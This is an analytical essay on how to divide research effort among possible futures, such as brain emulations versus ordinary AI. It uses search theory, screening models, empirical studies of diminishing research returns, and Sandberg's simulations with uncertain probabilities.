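| 3 | 61 / 38 / 1 | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| 6 | 47 / 36 / 17 | 89% | 88% | 86% |

With a small budget the division is less even than the probabilities, and with a large one it is more even. C should get nothing until K reaches 2.9, and less than its proportional 10% until K reaches 4.1. Every unit beyond 2.9 is split equally among the three scenarios, so their shares slowly converge. If K is below 0.7, even B gets nothing, and the funder should put everything into A despite diminishing returns. The earlier result that every scenario deserves some effort depended on the first bit of effort having unlimited marginal value, which it doesn't have here.

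Hanson and his critics could therefore both be right, but for different budgets. If only a few dozen people study the long-term future, they may be right to ignore many scenarios, but a field of thousands should spread out over more of them. Neither side can settle the disagreement by pointing to easy results on neglected scenarios, because every row of the table has some.

*The Theory of Search* (U.S. Coast Guard, 1996) includes an example that isolates the effect of diminishing returns. A lost object is somewhere in a square with an area of 25 units, with a 50% chance that it is in a smaller central square of 9 units. The available effort can cover half of the full square once. With a perfect sensor, which finds everything within a certain distance, covering the likeliest half fully succeeds 61% of the time, compared with 50% for covering the whole square thinly. A random search, whose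 returns diminish from the start, succeeds 38% of the time on the likeliest half and 39% on the whole square. All of these searches spread effort evenly over the chosen area. Koopman's rule allows heavier coverage in the centre, and would raise the random search's chance of success to 42% by putting about five-eighths of the effort in the central square.

When the target's possible locations are spread around a central point in a bell curve, the best plan is to search a disc that widens as more effort becomes available. Richardson's formula implies that the area of the disc doubles when effort quadruples. As searchers extend the edge, they also keep returning to the middle, where the target is most likely to be. A research field would similarly take up less likely scenarios one after another while continuing to work on the likely ones.

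The analogy is imperfect because a searcher who finds nothing in one region has evidence that the target is in another, while someone who studies a scenario usually gets no such signal about whether it will happen. This difference doesn't change the best plan. As Engler explains, Koopman showed for two regions that if a planner learns that the first search failed and then divides additional effort as well as possible, the total effort in each region is the same as if the full amount had been available from the start.

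Richardson reports a related result from L. D. Stone's book *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975). If the target stays still and returns diminish throughout, a plan that makes the best use of each successive portion of effort also makes the best use of the total. If every researcher in a field had gone where probability times marginal value was highest, the field would have had the best possible division at every size. Advice about where the next researcher should go would then never conflict with advice about how to divide the total effort. The two conflict in practice because people chose their scenarios for other reasons. They could also conflict if scenarios need initial work before they yield much, since returns then rise before they fall.

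De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought the exponential curve fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for some others, and extended the theory to other curves. Engler gives oil exploration and mine prospecting as examples of searches where the exponential assumption fails. Anyone who applies the theory to scenarios has even less reason to trust one particular curve, but the condition that marginal values be equal doesn't require the curve to be exponential.

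### When the cost is delay

Funders might care less about how much people know when a scenario arrives than about how long they then have to wait for a solution. If a problem needs a fixed amount of work and people work on it at a constant rate a, the wait is proportional to 1/a. Minimising the expected wait means minimising

p₁/a₁ + p₂/a₂ + … + p_N/a_N,

which is the −1/x case. Effort should then be proportional to the *square root* of probability, and a funder facing chances of 60%, 30% and 10% should divide it 47/33/19.

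Press derived this rule for security screening in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009). In the model, exactly one person in a large population is a malfeasor, and the authorities know the probability pᵢ that it is person i. Screeners pick people at random with chances qᵢ and keep no record of whom they have already cleared. If the malfeasor is person i, finding them takes 1/qᵢ checks on average, so the overall average is lowest when qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ.

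Screening people in proportion to their probabilities is no better than ignoring the probabilities. Each term pᵢ/qᵢ is then 1, so the average number of checks is N, the same as for a uniform choice. With two suspects at 90% and 10%, both methods take 2 checks on average, while the square-root rule takes 1.6. Proportional screening wastes effort by repeatedly picking the same likely but innocent people.

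This waste occurs only because the screeners don't remember whom they have checked. If they kept records, they could check the likelier suspect first and would need only 1.1 checks on average. Press recognised this but assumed that practical or moral constraints prevent such record-keeping at airports. Researchers do keep records, so his reason for the rule doesn't apply to them. The fixed-rate argument holds even with records, but only if people keep working at the same rate after they learn which scenario has arrived.

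That assumption is doubtful, because many researchers would switch to the scenario that had arrived. Suppose the problem takes D units of work, people have done x of them in advance, and once the scenario arrives everyone works on it at a combined rate R. The wait for a solution is then (D − x)/R. Each unit of early work shortens it by 1/R, so returns are constant up to D. If D is the same for both scenarios, the funder should finish the work on A before starting on B, which is the opposite of what the square-root rule recommends. The rule is more appropriate when researchers can't switch, for example because specialists take a decade to train, or when nobody can tell for a long time which scenario has arrived.

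Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that an airport doesn't get repeated chances to stop an attack and should minimise the probability that the attacker gets through. In his example, the authorities can screen 220 of 880 people. Forty of them have a 1% chance each of being the attacker, another 200 have a 0.25% chance each, and the remaining 640 have about a 0.016% chance each. The attacker gets through 75% of the time under uniform screening, 34% under the square-root rule, and 15% if the authorities screen the 220 likeliest people.

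Meng found that the best method becomes more even as the number of rounds rises, and approaches a uniform choice. This resembles the finite-stock result, with the number of rounds acting like the size of the budget, because someone who faces a chance q of screening in each of L rounds escapes them all with probability (1 − q)^L, which is close to e^(−qL) for small q. Using the probabilities still helps even when the best method is nearly uniform. In Meng's example, the attacker escapes the best method at most about a third as often as uniform screening, however many rounds there are. Similarly, in the case of three scenarios, the best division leaves 21% less undiscovered than an even one at any K above 2.9, although the shares in the two divisions become more alike as K rises.

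If research on a future scenario is useless unless it is finished by the time the scenario arrives, and there is little time left, a funder should concentrate on the likely scenarios. Square-root sharing suits problems that stay worth solving however late the answer comes.

### Preparing for the worst case

The maximin rule gives a more radical reason for an even division. It disregards the probabilities and makes the worst outcome as good as possible. If all scenarios are equally important and equally easy to study, the rule gives each the same effort, since otherwise the scenario with the least effort would be the worst case and the funder could improve it by moving effort there. Bleuler and colleagues get the same answer from their betting rule in the limit as β goes to minus infinity, so that η goes to infinity and α goes to zero. When the odds are unequal, their gambler bets most on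 the horses that pay least. Similarly, a funder who follows maximin should put the most effort into the scenarios that are hardest to study.

On aleph.se, Sandberg defended an even division on the grounds that it causes little regret, because some work will exist whatever happens. In the 90/10 case with square-root returns, an even division guarantees a value of 0.71, while the division with the highest expected value yields 0.99 if A happens but only 0.11 if B does. Choosing the even division therefore raises the value by about 0.60 in the unlikely scenario and lowers it by about 0.29 in the likely one. A government that would collapse if it were caught unprepared might reasonably accept that loss.

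Maximin is hard to accept as a general rule, though, because it gives every scenario a full share, however far-fetched. If someone adds an alien invasion to a list of four scenarios, each of the original four loses a fifth of its effort. The guarantee weakens as the list grows, falling to 0.1 for a hundred scenarios with square-root returns and the same budget. Hanson's one percent threshold is a more sensible version because it limits the guarantee to credible scenarios.

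### Weighting scenarios by their stakes

If good preparation matters more in some scenarios than in others, each term in the expected value needs a weight wᵢ for its stakes. The condition becomes wᵢpᵢ·f′(aᵢ) = λ, and the rule becomes

aᵢ ∝ (wᵢpᵢ)^(1/η).

When the stakes differ between futures, each future's probability is multiplied by its stakes. Suppose B, with its 10% chance, is ten times as consequential as A. Its weighted probability is then 1.0, against 0.9 for A, and it should get slightly more than half the effort under any of the three curves: 55% with square-root returns, 53% with logarithmic ones and 51% with −1/x. The disputed value of η affects the division much less here than the judgement that B's stakes are ten times as high.

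In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson warned that people can't judge how extreme a scenario's consequences would be until they have explored it, which complicates his "kicker", the extra weight he gives to extreme consequences. He would first divide effort in proportion to probability, then move some of it if a scenario began to look more or less extreme than the others. He wanted these adjustments to stay tentative, because the importance of early work depends on how extreme the outcomes are, multiplied by how much influence people have at each point along the way, and all of these are uncertain.

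Hanson's starting point is right if nothing distinguishes the stakes in advance. The expected value depends on each weight only through its average, so equal averages cancel out. But scenarios with uncertain stakes can still have different averages. Suppose B has an even chance of being as consequential as A or ten times as consequential. Its average weight is 5.5, and under logarithmic returns it should get 38% of the effort even before anyone has explored it. A division strictly proportional to probability would give it 10%.

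His advice to explore first is sounder. If the funder could find out which of the two cases is true before dividing the budget, it would give B 10% in one case and 53% in the other. This improvement is worth as much as a 10% larger budget, so the funder could spend up to about 9% of the original budget on finding out and still come out ahead, even if that work had no other use. It usually would have other uses, because answering the first questions about what could happen in a scenario also shows how much is at stake.

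It also makes sense to keep the adjustments small, because the barely studied scenarios that look most extreme will often be the ones whose stakes people have overestimated. Suppose the true stakes and the estimation errors both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and each accounts for half of the variation among estimates. A scenario that appears ten times as consequential as a typical one should then get a weight of only about three. Under logarithmic returns, B's share would be 26%, well above its probability but half of what the unadjusted estimate implied. Under square-root returns, the correction matters more because effort is proportional to the *square* of the weight, so B's share falls from 55% to 11%.

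## Measurements of how steeply research returns fall

A funder needs an estimate of η to apply any of these rules. One way to get it is to compare the returns from successive doublings of effort. Raising total effort from x to 2x adds an amount proportional to x^(1−η), so each doubling adds more than the one before if η is below 1, the same amount if η is 1, and less if η is above 1.

Many records come from fields where effort grew by a fairly steady percentage each year. Total effort to date then grows at the same rate as annual effort, and each doubling takes the same length of time. If annual output stayed level while effort grew, η is 1, however fast the growth was. η is below 1 if annual output rose and above 1 if it fell.

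### Level output from growing effort

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reasoned this way in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. According to Cotton-Barratt, Rescher observed that the number of first-rate discoveries had grown linearly with time while resources grew exponentially, and concluded that returns were logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt found the same pattern in US drug approvals, which have accumulated at a roughly steady rate despite exponentially growing resources. Both records imply η = 1. Cotton-Barratt was unsure whether the drug record is fully explained by easy discoveries being used up. For example, if regulators demanded larger trials each decade, each approval would cost more even if promising compounds were no harder to find.

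Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested Rescher's claim on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. He measured effort by the number of people working in each discipline and output by the number of first-rate contributors. He found that output grew as the logarithm of effort in mature fields, which implies η = 1, and as the square root in young ones, which implies η = 1/2, although the relationship fluctuated a lot over time. Ems are a much younger subject than ordinary AI, so the two scenarios may well have different exponents.

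The exponent also depends on how good a piece of work must be to count. Wagner-Döbler confirmed Rescher's prediction that output grows more slowly at higher levels of quality. He also mentions a model in which the number of works at a given level is a root of the total. With a square root, 10,000 papers would include 100 important ones, and 40,000 would include 200. If the total grows in proportion to effort, η is 0 for papers in general and 1/2 for important papers, while under Rescher's law it is 1 for first-rate discoveries. Wagner-Döbler found constant or even increasing returns for new formulas, theorems and axioms in nineteenth-century mathematics, so η was 0 or negative for these.

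Counting only the best work measures value more closely, but historians may name about the same number of great mathematicians per decade however many are working. A count of those names would then give η = 1 even if mathematics is not getting any harder.

### Percentages or transistors

The best-known modern study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues. In its data on computer chips, the number of transistors per chip grew by a steady 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. According to Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), the study's soybean data show yields growing by about 1% a year while research rose 6- to 24-fold, depending on the measure. Both cases imply η = 1. Corn yields grew by around 3% a year, but that rate seems to have declined, which implies η above 1.

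Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that these results depend on the unit of progress. Each researcher in 2014 produced an eighteenth as much as one in 1971 if an idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, but 64,197 times as much if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They make a similar point about medicine, where the number of researchers rose 4.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. The table converts their figures into exponents, using growth in annual effort as a proxy for growth in total effort.

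| Field | Unit of progress | Output per researcher | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Percentage growth in transistors | Fell 18-fold | 1 |
| Chips | Transistors added | Rose 64,197-fold | −3.8 |
| Medicine | Percentage growth in life expectancy | Fell 1.9-fold | 0.45 |
| Medicine | Ideas, if each further year of life takes more of them | Rose 1.2-fold | −0.1 |

Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life saved, because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years, not a steady percentage. Guzey and colleagues reply that anyone who picks the unit in which past progress was steady will find falling productivity wherever the number of researchers has grown. Choosing the unit this way also guarantees η = 1, so the chip record is poor evidence for logarithmic returns. The criticism weakens the medical results less, because output did not stay level in every case.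 Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen by factors of 1.2 to 25.3 for various cancers and heart disease.

Crops are a better test because η is nearly the same whether gains are measured in bushels or in percentages. If soybean yields grow by 1% a year for forty years, both the yield and the number of bushels gained each year rise by about half. With research up at least sixfold, η is then 0.8 or 0.9 in bushels and 1 in percentages. Guzey and colleagues maintain that all the crop yields rose in a straight line, in which case η is 1 in bushels and 1.1 to 1.2 in percentages.

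For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues calculate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark, and adds that innovations naturally do less for people's welfare as people get richer. If productivity grows by 2% a year, the annual gain in dollars rises by 29% with each doubling of research, so η is about 0.6 when gains are measured in dollars. But if a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, percentage growth is the better measure of gains in welfare, and η is 1 again.

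The right unit for measuring scenario research depends on whether insights multiply or add up. Cotton-Barratt suggested that the same process lies behind Moore's law and the rising cost of new drugs. Independent breakthroughs in chip production multiply, so two that each halve the cost of a chip cut it to a quarter, whereas a second new drug only adds one to the total. A finding about who should own copied minds is more like a new drug, because it may help a legislature as much as the previous finding did but won't double the value of all the earlier ones.

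### Returns to firms

Two studies of American firms seem to contradict Bloom and colleagues. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used census data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 to relate each firm's productivity to its accumulated research and development (R&D). They found that the marginal return to R&D had doubled since the 1970s. They also asked why managers kept raising research budgets if firms' research productivity was falling by 8–10% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimated. Such a decline would leave only 1–3% of the original productivity after 42 years.

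Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of R&D rose, and the elasticity of patents with respect to R&D (the percentage increase in patents when R&D rises by one percent) was flat or rising. If a firm's patents grow as a power of its R&D, η is 1 minus this elasticity, so η was flat or falling. The relationship between a firm's patents and its productivity growth was also fairly steady, but the growth that patents don't account for declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell instead.

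A firm's return on research can rise while the total return to everyone falls. Ando and colleagues infer that companies' innovations now make their rivals' technology obsolete sooner, which shortens the life of each innovation and reduces what research adds to overall growth. A funder of scenario research wants the total value of the work. If a legislator merely uses a new report on ems in place of an older one, the new report's author gains more than the legislator does. The exponent for total value could therefore be well above the one for firms.

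Long records have another weakness, because tools improve while effort grows. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that ideas get harder to find but people also get better at finding them, and that growth depends on the balance. Suppose the tools of 2014 made chip researchers twice as productive as they would have been with the tools of 1971. If the tools had stayed the same, output per researcher would have fallen 36-fold instead of 18-fold, and η would have been 1.24. A funder comparing two scenarios today needs the higher η, because researchers can use modern tools on either.

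Growing fields may also be unusual. Chip research attracted 18 times as many people partly because chips kept improving, while people tend to leave a field that stops producing results, so its record is shorter. Both problems therefore bias the long records towards concentration. The opposite bias is possible if a growing field has to recruit less able researchers, since output per person would then fall even if the problems were no harder.

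### Crowded fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, compared fields of different sizes instead of relying on one field's history. They used 90 million papers in 241 subjects and gave each paper a "disruption" score, which is positive for papers that tend to displace earlier work and negative for papers that tend to build on it. The percentages below come from their fitted curves, and the numbers of papers are calculated from those percentages.

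| Papers per year in the field | Among the most disruptive 5% of all papers | Positive disruption score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8%, or 88 papers | 49%, or 490 papers |
| 10,000 | 3.6%, or 360 papers | 27%, or 2,700 papers |
| 100,000 | 0.6%, or 600 papers | 13%, or 13,000 papers |

Increasing the number of papers from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 272 highly disruptive ones, and increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000 adds another 240. These gains are nearly equal, so returns are close to logarithmic, with η about 1.05. When all papers that are disruptive at all are counted, the second gain is almost five times the first and η is about 0.3. As in Wagner-Döbler's data, a stricter standard of quality gives a higher exponent.

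Chu and Evans attribute falling returns to a shortage of attention. Readers who face too many papers judge new ones by their relation to famous ones, and the new ideas crowd each other out. The ranking of a field's fifty most-cited papers has a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000. If this explanation is right, a crowded field may still hold many unnoticed good ideas, and its returns would recover if fewer people published. Under the finite-stock model, returns would not recover, because people leaving the field would not replenish the stock of ideas.

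In their paper's supplement, Chu and Evans consider whether a field's age could explain both its size and its fixed set of famous papers. They can't rule this out, though size still had an effect after they allowed for time. On either explanation, a newcomer has a better chance of changing people's minds in a small field, which favours Hanson's advice to the next researcher. The evidence favours his view of total effort less, since an exponent of 1.05 implies almost the same division as a proportional rule.

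### Larger grants

Studies of grants measure what happens when one researcher gets more money. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) examined 374 Canadian university researchers who won grants in 2002 from the country's natural sciences council. They compared four years of grant money with papers published from 2003 to 2006 and with the citations those papers had received by 2012. They assumed that output is proportional to funding raised to the power b, so η = 1 − b.

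| Output | η, animal biology | η, chemistry | η, ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Citations | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.27 |
| Citations of the best paper | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The standard errors are between 0.11 and 0.21, and funding accounts for at most 28% of the variation between researchers. Fortin and Currie conclude that councils should give small grants to many people. They estimate that two researchers with average grants produce 20% more very highly cited papers than one researcher with double the money.

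The same exponents imply that scenario research should be concentrated rather than spread widely. If researchers are equally promising, any positive η makes an equal division among them best. But scenarios have unequal probabilities, and an η below 1 favours the likely ones more than proportionally. At η = 0.6, two scenarios with chances of 90% and 10% should get 97.5% and 2.5% of the effort. A funder could therefore consistently give every researcher a small grant and ask nearly all of them to study the same scenario.

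The estimates are also unreliable. Able researchers win larger grants and would probably publish more anyway, so the true effect of money is probably weaker than the comparison suggests. Fortin and Currie found that researchers whose funding increased did not publish more on average. On the other hand, the grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, but the researcher's own time is also part of the effort. If that time costs $150,000 and the grant doubles from $30,000 to $60,000, total spending rises by only 17%. With b = 0.4, output rises by 32%, which would mean *increasing* returns to total spending.

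A more basic problem with reading η from b is that the method can never give an exponent above 1 unless more money reduces output. Suppose value follows 1 − 1/x, so that η is 2. Doubling effort from 5 to 10 raises value from 0.8 to 0.9, and fitting a power to these two points gives b = 0.17, or η = 0.83. The small values of b for very highly cited papers could therefore come from a curve that is levelling off. Fortin and Currie saw no plateau in their data, but they cite a finding that the productivity of researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health levelled off above $700,000 a year.

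Some research groups seem too small. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) surveyed German groups in three fields and found increasing returns at some sizes and at least constant returns at others, so η was zero or negative. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) lists several arguments for concentrated funding, including that small groups often lack the critical mass for fruitful interaction and that science sometimes needs telescopes or particle accelerators. The argument about equipment matters little here, because an economist can study ems with a desk and a library. Critical mass could matter more if, for example, studying a scenario requires an economist, a neuroscientist and a lawyer to work together.

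Even a perfect study of grants would leave out part of what a funder needs to know. A researcher with a large grant may run out of time to supervise students while the topic still has many unanswered questions. Funding a second researcher avoids that limit, but the two may make the same findings.

### Hanson's square root

Hanson has also estimated how research progress depends on the number of researchers. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he argued that ordinary AI would not arrive within hours of the first ems, even if many ems worked on it. He wrote that people had measured the relationship in some cases, and that "it looks more like a square root dependence". He refers to *The Age of Em* for this and names no study in the post.

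He also argues indirectly that if innovation rose in proportion to the number of formal researchers, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster, but he saw little sign of that. This is weak evidence about total returns, because countries can use each other's discoveries, so a country's research could do the world a great deal of good without making that country grow much faster than its neighbours.

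A square root means η = 1/2, so total effort should favour the likely scenarios more than in proportion to their probability. At the ten-to-one odds where Hanson's bet breaks even, the best division of effort is a hundred to one. He thought ordinary AI got at least a hundred times as much attention as ems, and at exactly that ratio the next researcher would have no reason to prefer either scenario. If the chance of ems coming first is 1 in 5, the best ratio drops to sixteen to one, and with attention still split a hundred to one, the next researcher adds 2.5 times as much by working on ems. His advice then holds because ems are likelier than the bet required, even if returns don't fall steeply.

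A square root in the number of people working *at the same time* may also leave out the using up of easy findings. Suppose annual progress is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers and inversely proportional to what they have already found. If F is the total found and N the number of researchers, then

dF/dt = √N / F, so F² = 2t√N.

After a fixed number of years, F is proportional to the fourth root of N, and η is 3/4. If difficulty instead rises exponentially with each finding, F ends up growing with the logarithm of N, and η approaches 1. So Hanson could accept the square root and still believe in an exponent close to 1, but he would need a further reason to believe in one above 1.

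### Forecasts and scenarios

On aleph.se, Sandberg wrote that returns diminish strongly for most kinds of forecasting and for attempts to narrow uncertainty about scenario probabilities in areas such as climate modelling. He used this to defend Hanson's conclusion after his own model had contradicted it, but he cited no measurements.

There is a statistical reason to believe him. If n forecasters estimate a quantity and their errors are independent, the squared error of their average is proportional to 1/n. This is the −1/x curve, with η = 2. If the harm from a mistake is proportional to its size rather than its square, η is 1.5. Real forecasters share some of their errors, and adding more forecasters can't remove the shared part. If half of each person's squared error is common to everyone, a squared error of 100 for one forecaster falls to 75 for two and 55 for ten, but never below 50.

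So Hanson's withdrawn rule could be right for some kinds of work on the future and wrong for others. An estimate of the typical wage of an em improves through averaging, so effort should be divided more evenly than the probabilities. A list of the laws that ems would make obsolete grows through search, for which the records of discovery suggest exponents of about 1 or less. The exponent for lists also depends on how fast later findings lose value. With Fortin and Currie's slope of 0.4 for papers, η is 0.6 if all papers are equally useful, but 1.4 if the value of the nth paper falls as 1/n².

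A commenter under Sandberg's post asked for a dataset on how fast the insight gained from more work on scenarios diminishes, and thought there might already be results for chess or Go. Someone agreed in a reply and suggested looking at the work of the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong. The studies of papers, patents, crops and drugs don't measure returns to scenario analysis itself. Scenario analyses are also harder to score, since nobody can check how useful an analysis of ems was until ems exist.

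Researchers could get a first estimate from scenarios that resolve quickly, such as the possible outcomes of a court case or an election. They could give different analysts 10, 20, 40 or 80 hours to prepare for one outcome, and keep only the cases in which that outcome occurred. Officials could then use the reports to make decisions, and independent judges could score those decisions. If η is 1/2, going from 40 to 80 hours should improve the decisions twice as much as going from 10 to 20. If η is 1, the two improvements should be equal, and if η is 2, the improvement from 40 to 80 hours should be a quarter as large as the one from 10 to 20.

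## Dividing effort when the probabilities are themselves uncertain

All the rules so far take the probability of each scenario as given. In practice nobody knows the chance that ems will arrive before ordinary AI, and Sandberg suspected that this was why his first model had contradicted both Hanson's intuition and his own. He therefore ran four versions of the model on aleph.se. The funder knows the true probabilities in the first, has only random guesses in the second, has partly correct estimates in the third, and can pay to improve the estimates in the fourth.

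### Known probabilities

All four versions have square-root returns and compare different values of the allocation exponent α. Sandberg drew new probabilities for every run. With two scenarios, the first scenario's probability was equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. With a hundred, every list of probabilities adding up to 1 was equally likely, so the most likely scenario had an average probability of only about 5%.

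Sandberg showed his results mainly as graphs. The averages in this table come from solving his model directly, not from his post.

| Division | α | Two scenarios | A hundred scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 0.707 | 0.100 |
| Proportional | 1 | 0.800 | 0.132 |
| Best | 2 | 0.812 | 0.141 |
| Everything on the likeliest | no limit | 0.750 | 0.052 |

Small mistakes about α lose little value. A proportional division loses 1.4% of the best value with two scenarios and 6% with a hundred. Setting α to 3 loses about 0.5% with two and about 3% with a hundred. Large mistakes are more serious when there are many scenarios. Putting all the effort into the most likely of a hundred scenarios yields half as much as ignoring the probabilities.

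Sandberg thought that logarithmic returns would have made the differences smaller still. This is true for an even division. With two scenarios, a funder who divides effort evenly needs a budget 32% larger to match the best division under square-root returns, and 21% larger under logarithmic returns. But Sandberg's claim is false at high values of α, because a logarithm falls without limit as a scenario's share approaches zero.

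A funder who gives more to likelier scenarios also takes on more risk. With two scenarios, an even division does better than any α above zero 25% of the time, which is how often the less likely scenario happens. With a hundred scenarios and α = 2, an even division does better about 41% of the time, although it does much worse on average.

### Guesses and half-guesses

When the estimates are pure noise, an even division is best. With two scenarios, the average value falls from 0.707 to 0.667 if the funder divides effort in proportion to the estimates, and to 0.623 at α = 2. With a hundred scenarios, it falls from 0.100 to 0.089 under proportional division and to 0.071 at α = 2. Sandberg called the loss "rather mild", which describes proportional division better than α = 2, where the funder loses 29% with a hundred scenarios.

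Sandberg attributed the mildness to rare successes. A funder who puts everything on one random scenario out of a hundred gets nothing 99% of the time and the maximum value of 1 otherwise. He compared this to the pundit who knows one big thing, studies the wrong future most of the time, and wins great praise when the future he studied happens.

He also noted that an even division may not be possible if each scenario needs a minimum effort. Ignorance of the probabilities is then a reason to spread effort only across as many scenarios as can each get that minimum. Suppose work on a scenario is useless unless it gets a tenth of the budget. The funder can then cover only ten of the hundred scenarios, and the average value drops from 0.100 to 0.032.

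For the intermediate case, Sandberg mixed the true probabilities with random ones. The funder sees βP + (1 − β)Q, where P is the true probability of a scenario, Q is a random one, and β is the weight on the true probability. He found that the best α was about 2 when β was one half and grew roughly as 4β.

The line can't continue all the way to β = 1, because the funder then knows the true probabilities and the best α is exactly 2, not 4. The best α is also exactly 2 at β = 1/2. Sandberg drew P and Q in the same way, so someone who sees only their average has no reason to think that either is higher. The average is therefore the best estimate of the true probability, and the funder should use it like any other probability.

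Between these two points, the best α rises and then falls. With two scenarios, it reaches nearly 3 when β is about 0.7. Mixing in noise pulls the figures towards each other, and when there is this little noise, it pulls them too close together. A mixed figure of 60% then corresponds to a true chance of 64% on average, and a higher α compensates for the difference. So Sandberg was right that a funder who knows almost nothing should spread effort evenly and one who knows a fair amount should favour the likely scenarios, but the best α does not keep rising as the funder learns more.

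### Correcting the estimates first

A simpler approach is to turn unreliable figures into the best available probabilities and then apply the usual exponent. This works because, as with uncertain stakes, only the mean affects the expected value. If the chance of ems is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, a funder who must decide now should divide effort exactly as for a firm 10%. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, makes this point about the failure of nuclear power plants. He imagines a definitive number that a person would adopt as the probability if they knew it, and shows that a decision made without further information must use the mean of that number, not its median.

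The difference between the mean and the median is large for remote possibilities. Suppose a funder thinks that a scenario's chance is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The median is 1% but the mean is 3.7%. Under logarithmic returns, the scenario should get 3.7% of the effort. Under square-root returns with one alternative, it should get about 14 times as much effort as it would if its chance were known to be 1%. Uncertainty that spans orders of magnitude therefore tends to increase the share of effort that unlikely scenarios should get.

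*When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* questions official advice to quantify doubts about probabilities, because it finds that doing so often has no value as information. The doubt does matter if the funder can learn more before spending the money. In Howard's example, the failure of one plant can significantly raise the probability people should assign to a second plant failing. Similarly, someone torn between 1% and 19% for ems should change their mind a lot after a breakthrough in brain scanning, so they have more reason to hold back part of the budget than someone who is sure of 10%.

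Distrusting an estimate also changes the mean probability. Suppose a forecaster puts future A at 90% and future B at 10%, and the funder would otherwise think them equally likely. If the funder gives the forecast half weight, the corrected chances are 70% and 30%.

| Weight on the forecast | Corrected chances, A / B | Best division, square-root returns | Best division, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
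| 100% | 90 / 10 | 99 / 1 | 90 / 10 |
| 75% | 80 / 20 | 94 / 6 | 80 / 20 |
| 62.5% | 75 / 25 | 90 / 10 | 75 / 25 |
| 50% | 70 / 30 | 84 / 16 | 70 / 30 |
| 0% | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

At half weight, square-root returns lead to a division of about 84/16, which is more even than the stated odds of 90/10 but less even than the corrected odds of 70/30. A funder who took the forecast at face value would divide effort 99/1 and lose about 4% of the value they could have had.

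We have good reason to distrust long-range forecasts, and Hanson's scenario may be a century away. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that forecasters looking five years ahead find it very hard to do much better than chance, and that those who manage it don't beat simple extrapolation.

The probability estimate for the scenario that looks most likely also deserves more suspicion than the others. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be one that is too high by chance. The same happens with probabilities. If three scenarios are equally likely and each estimate has an independent error of typically 10 percentage points, the highest estimate will be about 8.5 points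 too high on average. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian corrections, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism".

A funder should correct a forecast towards whatever they would believe without it, which won't always be equal odds. If history or physics already suggests odds of 99 to 1, a half-trusted forecast of 90/10 becomes 94.5/5.5, which is further from equal than the forecast itself. Correcting towards equal odds regardless would mean giving an alien invasion a 25% chance because a half-trusted forecaster called it impossible.

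Whether doubt makes Hanson's withdrawn claim true therefore depends on what he meant by "probabilities". If he meant the figures that experts or polls report, the claim can be true even under square-root returns, as long as the funder gives those figures little enough weight (below 62.5% for stated odds of 90/10). If he meant a person's considered beliefs, which already allow for how little anyone knows, doubt makes no further difference, and whether the claim is true depends on η as before. The second reading seems more natural, since he was giving his own view of how likely the scenarios were.

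Uncertainty about the odds changes his advice to the next researcher more. Under square-root returns, a newcomer had no reason to prefer either scenario when ordinary AI was ten times as likely as ems and received a hundred times as much attention. A newcomer who gives those odds only half weight, and would otherwise think the two scenarios equally likely, should raise the chance of ems from 9% to 30%. They would then add about four times as much by working on ems as by working on ordinary AI.

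### Paying for better probabilities

In Sandberg's last version, the funder first spends a fraction γ of the budget on estimating the probabilities of N scenarios, and then divides what remains. He set

β = √(γ/N) / C,

where C measures how hard it is to get information. For example, with a hundred scenarios and C = 0.1, spending a quarter of the budget produces estimates that are half truth and half noise.

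Sandberg then gave the best exponent as α = √(2γ/(NC²)), which is √2 times β. But his earlier result was 4β, which gives √(16γ/(NC²)), almost three times as large. Both formulas also lack an upper limit. At C = 0.01, β passes 1 once the funder has spent 1% of the budget, which is impossible because 1 represents complete knowledge. If he used his formula to draw his curves, they understate the value of learning when information is costly, because the funder they describe makes too little use of what it learns.

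The next table repeats the exercise for a hundred scenarios with β capped at 1. It uses the best straight-line estimate of each true probability, so the figures are approximate.

| Difficulty of learning (C) | Best share of budget for learning | Gain over an even division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 0.1 | about 25% | about 6% |
| 0.01 | about 1% | about 40% |

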